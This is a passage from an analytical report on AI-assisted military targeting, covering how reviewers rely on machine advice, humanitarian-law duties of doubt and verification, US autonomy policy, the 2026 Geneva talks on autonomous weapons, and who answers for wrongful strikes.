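| Describing the adviser as well tested | Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds, against 4.6% for an adviser still in testing; young civilians showed no real difference | Kahn and colleagues |
| Stating a lower accuracy for the machine | Reviewers caught more of its errors but rejected more of its correct answers | Kokje and colleagues |
| Telling reviewers to ignore the machine | They still did better when it was right than when it was wrong | Earlier work cited by Kokje and colleagues |
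| Similarity scores instead of "match" or "no match" | No gain in accuracy, but less biased answers | Earlier work cited by Kokje and colleagues |
| Ten seconds of viewing instead of two | Accuracy with the machine's help rose from 77.6% to 79.8% | Hua and colleagues |
| More candidate faces on the screen at once | Fewer false alarms when the wanted person was not among them | Naser and colleagues |
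| Combining independent human and machine answers by a formula | More accurate than either alone | Earlier work cited by Hua and colleagues |

Software can also help by finding evidence and leaving the judgement to the analyst. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 people a realistic German military intelligence task, using 50 news articles related to a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Under time pressure, participants with a tool that searched and summarised the articles and cited its sources produced better assessments than the control group, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The sample was small, one of the researchers worked for the AI company Aleph Alpha, and the paper warns about the tool's limits with contradictory information.

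The formula in the table's last row gave the clearest gain, but it requires reviewers to reach their own judgement before seeing the machine's. That is difficult when analysts receive only files the software has flagged, because receiving a file reveals the machine's answer. An agency could hide the answer by adding unflagged people to the queue. Adding one for every flag would double the work, and officials would be reading the files of thousands more people whom nothing had marked as suspicious.

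## Legal limits and responsibility for AI-assisted strikes

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on how wars are fought, does not mention scores, thresholds or algorithms. Its duties fall on the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, whatever software they use. Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in targeting they may use AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." How much protection human decision-making offers depends on what the law requires of the people deciding.

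### The rules of attack

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. Both countries are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe they have a legal duty to.

| Rule | What an attacker must do | Does it bind the United States and Israel? |
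| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction | Attack only fighters, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects | Yes, as custom |
| Doubt | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and presume that a house or school is not in military use | Disputed as custom |
| Proportionality | Refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Yes, as custom |
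| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and stop if the target turns out to be civilian | Yes in substance, though perhaps not in every detail of the treaty |
| Weapon review | Check that a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful before using it | Not by treaty, though the Pentagon's own policy requires reviews |

In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Until then, the manual had denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status, a view that the law professor Adil Haque and others had criticised for years. The revision did not specify how confident commanders must be that a person is not protected.

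Israel's Supreme Court held in a 2006 ruling on targeted killings that the army needs thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activity before an attack, must verify carefully in case of doubt, and must investigate independently afterward. A 20-second check that a target is male seems unlikely to meet that standard.

Lawyers also disagree about who counts as a fighter, and this changes what counts as an error. In guidance from 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that a member of a non-state armed group loses civilian protection only if his continuing role is to fight. The United States takes the broader view that membership of the group can be enough. Suppose a list of 1,000 people contains 900 members of an armed group, 700 of whom fight and 200 of whom cook or keep accounts. The list is 10% wrong if membership is enough and 30% wrong under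 the ICRC's definition. A programmer who labels the training data has to choose between these definitions, which is a legal decision even if he doesn't realize it.

### Does doubt imply a maximum error rate?

If any doubt barred an attack, the only lawful error rate would be zero, and no army could fight. States and lawyers have therefore proposed several limits on how much doubt is acceptable.

When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information. In 2003, the judges in the Galić case at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, from the information he had, that the person was a combatant. A group of experts on air warfare wrote in a 2009 manual that doubt bars an attack when it would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

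Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, specialists in the law of war, argued in 2019 that the certainty an attacker needs varies with what is at stake. Under the ICRC's guidance, attackers should be as certain as they reasonably can be in the circumstances, but they need not meet the standard of a criminal trial.

None of these answers includes a number. One reason is that the rule applies to each person attacked, whereas an error rate describes a whole list. Another is that a soldier under fire can find out less than an analyst with a week to prepare. Finally, if the law allowed a 5% error rate, a commander whose list was 5% wrong might stop checking.

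An error rate is evidence about an individual. If an officer knows only that a man is on a list that is 90% right, as the Israeli army believed Lavender's was, he should think there is a 10% chance that the man is a civilian. If the man's score is near the threshold, the chance is probably higher. However confident the officer feels, he would need more information about the man to justify having less doubt.

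The duty to take precautions then matters more than any maximum. Suppose a list of 1,000 people contains 900 fighters and 100 civilians. A further check confirms 95% of the fighters but also wrongly confirms 20% of the civilians.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are civilians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the list | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Confirmed by the check | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |

The check spares 80 civilians, but also 45 fighters the army could have attacked. If the army had the time and means to run the check, attacking without it would breach the duty to verify, even if a 10% error rate would have been acceptable when no check was possible. The most defensible reading is therefore that the law sets no maximum error rate, but requires attackers to remove whatever doubt they feasibly can and not to attack if a reasonable person would still hesitate.

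An army can argue that it has too many targets for careful checks to be feasible. That argument is reasonable when an enemy is attacking, but weak when the army itself created the long list of targets, because the duty to check applies to each attack and the army could attack fewer people.

In the Iran war, according to an essay on the defence site War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours left about 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes that one person made every decision in turn on the day itself. Staff had prepared the first day's target list in advance and could have divided the work among many people, so the pace of the strikes didn't prevent them from checking it.

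The duty to take precautions also covers mistakes that nobody notices. The analysts who relied on an outdated database entry for the school in Minab may have had no doubts about it. A rule that applied only when analysts had doubts would give them a reason not to check. The duty to verify applies whether or not they have doubts, provided that someone can show which checks were feasible.

An error rate also affects proportionality, but less than one might expect. In the invented case of 100 strikes on men marked by Lavender, most of the civilian deaths came from the decision to bomb family homes, not from marking the wrong men. Proportionality also does not override the doubt rule. If the army must presume that the marked man is a civilian, it may not target him, whatever advantage it expects.

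### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires rigorous testing and legal review.

The phrase is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of human judgment depends on the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. For example, Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) notes that a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input at the time of use than a munition circling over a city. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised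 the update for not resolving ambiguities in the 2012 version.

The phrase also concerns design, so a weapon meets the requirement if it allows its operators to use their judgement, even if they lack the time to do so. A separate provision requires people who operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* contains little about decision-support systems because it covers weapons. It excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks buildings or scores people doesn't fire anything, so on the plain wording the directive doesn't apply to it, even if an officer approves every entry without reading it. The law of war applies to the resulting strike, but the directive's testing rules don't apply to the software. The EU's AI Act also exempts military systems.

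The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the document foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

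A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline passed in early September with no new version publicly known, and in mid-September the press still treated the 2023 directive as current policy.

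### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report that contains elements for a possible international instrument.

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Software like Lavender seems to fall outside this definition if people approve each name and crews fly the aircraft. But the boundary is not sharp. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing session, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous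 Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that sensors and analytical software could therefore count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they may feed data to one. They might then need a legal review, though it is unclear whether the experts intended this.

The July draft was stronger than the final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the countries that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

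| Subject | Before the final changes | Adopted report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How systems work | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | References to all four removed |
| Stage covered | Included design and development | References removed |
| Applicable law | All international law | Only humanitarian law |
| Ethics | Mentioned | Removed |

The loss of explainability matters most for scores. An officer who can't find out why software marked a man has little basis for deciding how much doubt remains. The EU court barred self-learning software from passenger screening for a similar reason. Some of the resistance was technical. In a separate United Nations transcript, one delegation said that the words have different technical meanings and that it wanted a system to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That wording would have been a reasonable compromise.

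The wording on human control may also have changed. The draft referred to "human judgement and control", but the American and Turkish delegates later spoke of "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". In March the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the final report as affirming that compliance with the law requires human control.

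The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had proposed two further limits that would have gone beyond existing law: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank is always a military object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by killing wounded or surrendering soldiers.

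Before the report was adopted, Turkey, which like the United States and Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that the word "must" in the report reflects only duties a state already has. On that reading, the passage on legal reviews creates no new duty for Turkey, and the United States and Israel could argue the same.

At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia repeated that it saw no need for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The United States praised the report and wanted more time to work out how existing law applies.

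In November the treaty's members met to decide what to do with the report. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which summarises Reuters. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible instrument but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

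The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the result and pointed out that, a month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The General Assembly could host separate talks that no single state could veto, but a treaty negotiated there would bind only the states that joined it.

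Even the treaty that campaigners want would probably leave most of the software in the recent cases alone, because a person approved those strikes.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

When a strike kills someone whom software wrongly marked, four parties could answer for it. Each would face a different legal test.

Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but a prosecutor must prove that the attacker meant to do so. An operator who believed the software can argue in his defence that he thought he was attacking a fighter. The Galić judges accepted that recklessness can be enough. But the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires "intent and knowledge", and the court's judges have held that awareness of a risk is not enough.

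Scores make this test hard to apply. Suppose an officer approves strikes on 30 people in a day from a list that is 90% right, without checking the names himself. He should expect three of them to be civilians, and the chance that all 30 are fighters is only about 4%. He can be almost certain that he has approved the killing of at least one civilian, but he doesn't know which target it was. Criminal courts usually judge one attack at a time, and in each attack the target was probably a fighter.

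US military law also has the lesser offence of dereliction of duty, which a prosecutor can prove by showing negligence. That charge would fit an analyst who skipped a required check. But commanders decide whether to bring charges, and an analyst who was told to check only the target's sex broke no instruction by checking nothing else.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is responsible for crimes committed by subordinates if he had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, so if the operator made an honest mistake, the commander is not liable under this doctrine.

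A commander's own orders are a better basis for a case. Choosing the threshold, cutting the number of checks or allowing 20 civilian deaths per junior militant could each be evidence against him. For a disproportionate attack, the ICC's prosecutor must prove that he knew the civilian harm would be "clearly" excessive. This is hard to prove because the law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, and the records that would show what he knew are usually secret.

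There is no agreed standard for how closely a commander should supervise such software. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three use the word "appropriate", and a court would have to decide what it means.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so a claim against it doesn't require identifying the guilty individual or proving intent. The claimant only has to show that the attack broke a rule, for example because the army skipped a feasible check. If the attackers took the required precautions and made a reasonable mistake, the attack may be lawful, in which case the state owes the victims' families no reparation.

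Families of people killed in strikes have trouble finding a court to hear their claims. Relatives of people killed by US drones lost their lawsuits in American courts, and foreign courts generally cannot judge a state's military operations. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only if both have consented. Prosecuting individuals can be easier because the accused's state does not always have to consent. The International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine has joined the court, although Israel has not. The United States sometimes pays families condolence money without admitting fault.

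A company that supplies the software could face a civil claim for a defective product or, in an extreme case, a criminal charge of assisting a war crime. Under the ICC's statute, a prosecutor must show that the helper acted in order to make the crime easier to commit. Selling software to an army for general use would not prove that.

In the United States, suppliers can also use the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that adapts its commercial software may find it harder to show that the government approved precise specifications. Even so, a claimant would need to prove that a defect caused the death.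 In the case of Minab, Palantir could argue that its software displayed a label that the government had entered and failed to correct.

### The responsibility gap

The obstacles above mostly concern proof, and better records or a different court could remove some of them. Some philosophers argue that learning machines create a deeper problem, because nobody deserves the blame for the harm they cause.

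Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 article that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally held responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

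In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow asked who could be held responsible when a fully autonomous weapon kills someone. He argued that blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned about the risks and the weapon then made choices they did not program. Blaming the commander is unfair to the extent that his orders did not determine those choices, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using fully autonomous weapons would be wrong.

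The most common reply is that people who deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for taking that risk. A man who releases a dangerous dog in a playground cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know which child it would bite. The United States similarly argues in Geneva that commanders, operators and those who design or approve a weapon remain accountable throughout its life.

This reply works well for foreseeable kinds of mistake. It is less convincing when testing gave good reason to think a weapon was safe, but nobody is to blame for a genuine accident with an ordinary bomb either. So Sparrow's argument needs a further premise, which people dispute, that it is worse for a death to have no culprit when a machine chose the victim.

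Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a harder case, in which a weapon that continues to learn in combat mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. The test results that led an official to approve the weapon may no longer apply because it has changed since, but someone still decided to let it keep learning without a new test.

Lavender, as the officers described it, does not fit Matthias's argument. People chose the training labels, set the threshold, found from a sample that about one name in ten was wrong, and decided to stop checking. They could predict roughly how many mistakes the system would make, though not which names would be wrong. Responsibility is still hard to assign because different people made these choices and each can blame another. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which long predates AI.

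The gap in such cases comes from the law's focus on a guilty individual. The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when nobody committed a crime, under a system she called "war torts". Extending the idea to decision-support software would give armies a financial reason to lower their error rates. But the states with the most advanced software would have to agree to it, and several of them have just blocked a commitment to binding rules.

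### The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan

Since the courts have provided so little, an army's own institutions matter more. In August 2022, after the Kabul drone strike and press investigations of other errors, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It aimed to place specialists in military commands, improve investigations and reduce mistakes in identifying targets, including those caused by confirmation bias. It also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law that December. The Pentagon therefore can't abolish the centre on its own, but it can leave it understaffed.

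That is roughly what has happened to the wider plan, for example through the staff cuts at Central Command before the Minab strike. Airwars cites a May 2026 review by the Pentagon's inspector general as evidence that the administration has cut funding for critical roles in civilian protection. The targeting doctrine revised in April has new material on reducing civilian harm, but applying it requires specialists.

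Since 2018, Congress has also required the Pentagon to report each year on the civilians its operations kill. The report on 2025 became public in August 2026. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) breaks down the 153 deaths it attributes to strikes in Yemen.

| Strike | Civilians killed, by the Pentagon's count |
| --- | --- |
| Sheikh's home in Sanaa, 6 April 2025 | 5 |
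| Ras Isa port, 17 April 2025 | 80 |
| Detention centre | 68 |

The port strike was the deadliest the United States had acknowledged since a 2017 strike for which it admitted 105 civilian deaths. Most of the dead were port staff. Even perfect recognition of the port would not have prevented these deaths, because nearly everyone working at a military target can be a civilian.

Airwars had referred all three cases to the military. This is encouraging because it means the Pentagon will acknowledge a large number of deaths when outsiders bring it evidence. It also suggests that errors may go unrecorded where no outsiders are counting deaths. Airwars credits the United States as one of the few countries whose military publishes such a report. The report on 2026 should cover the war with Iran, and could be the first to record whether software contributed to a civilian death.

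On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members that can hold hearings but cannot pass bills, examined the military use of AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The following week Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with concerns that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

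Neither the hearing nor the letter can force an answer. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) described steps in the Senate to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, and found that important gaps in protection for civilians remained. A useful law would require the military to record which strikes used software, what the software recommended and what the reviewer did. An investigator could then find out whether a check was feasible and whether anyone carried it out.
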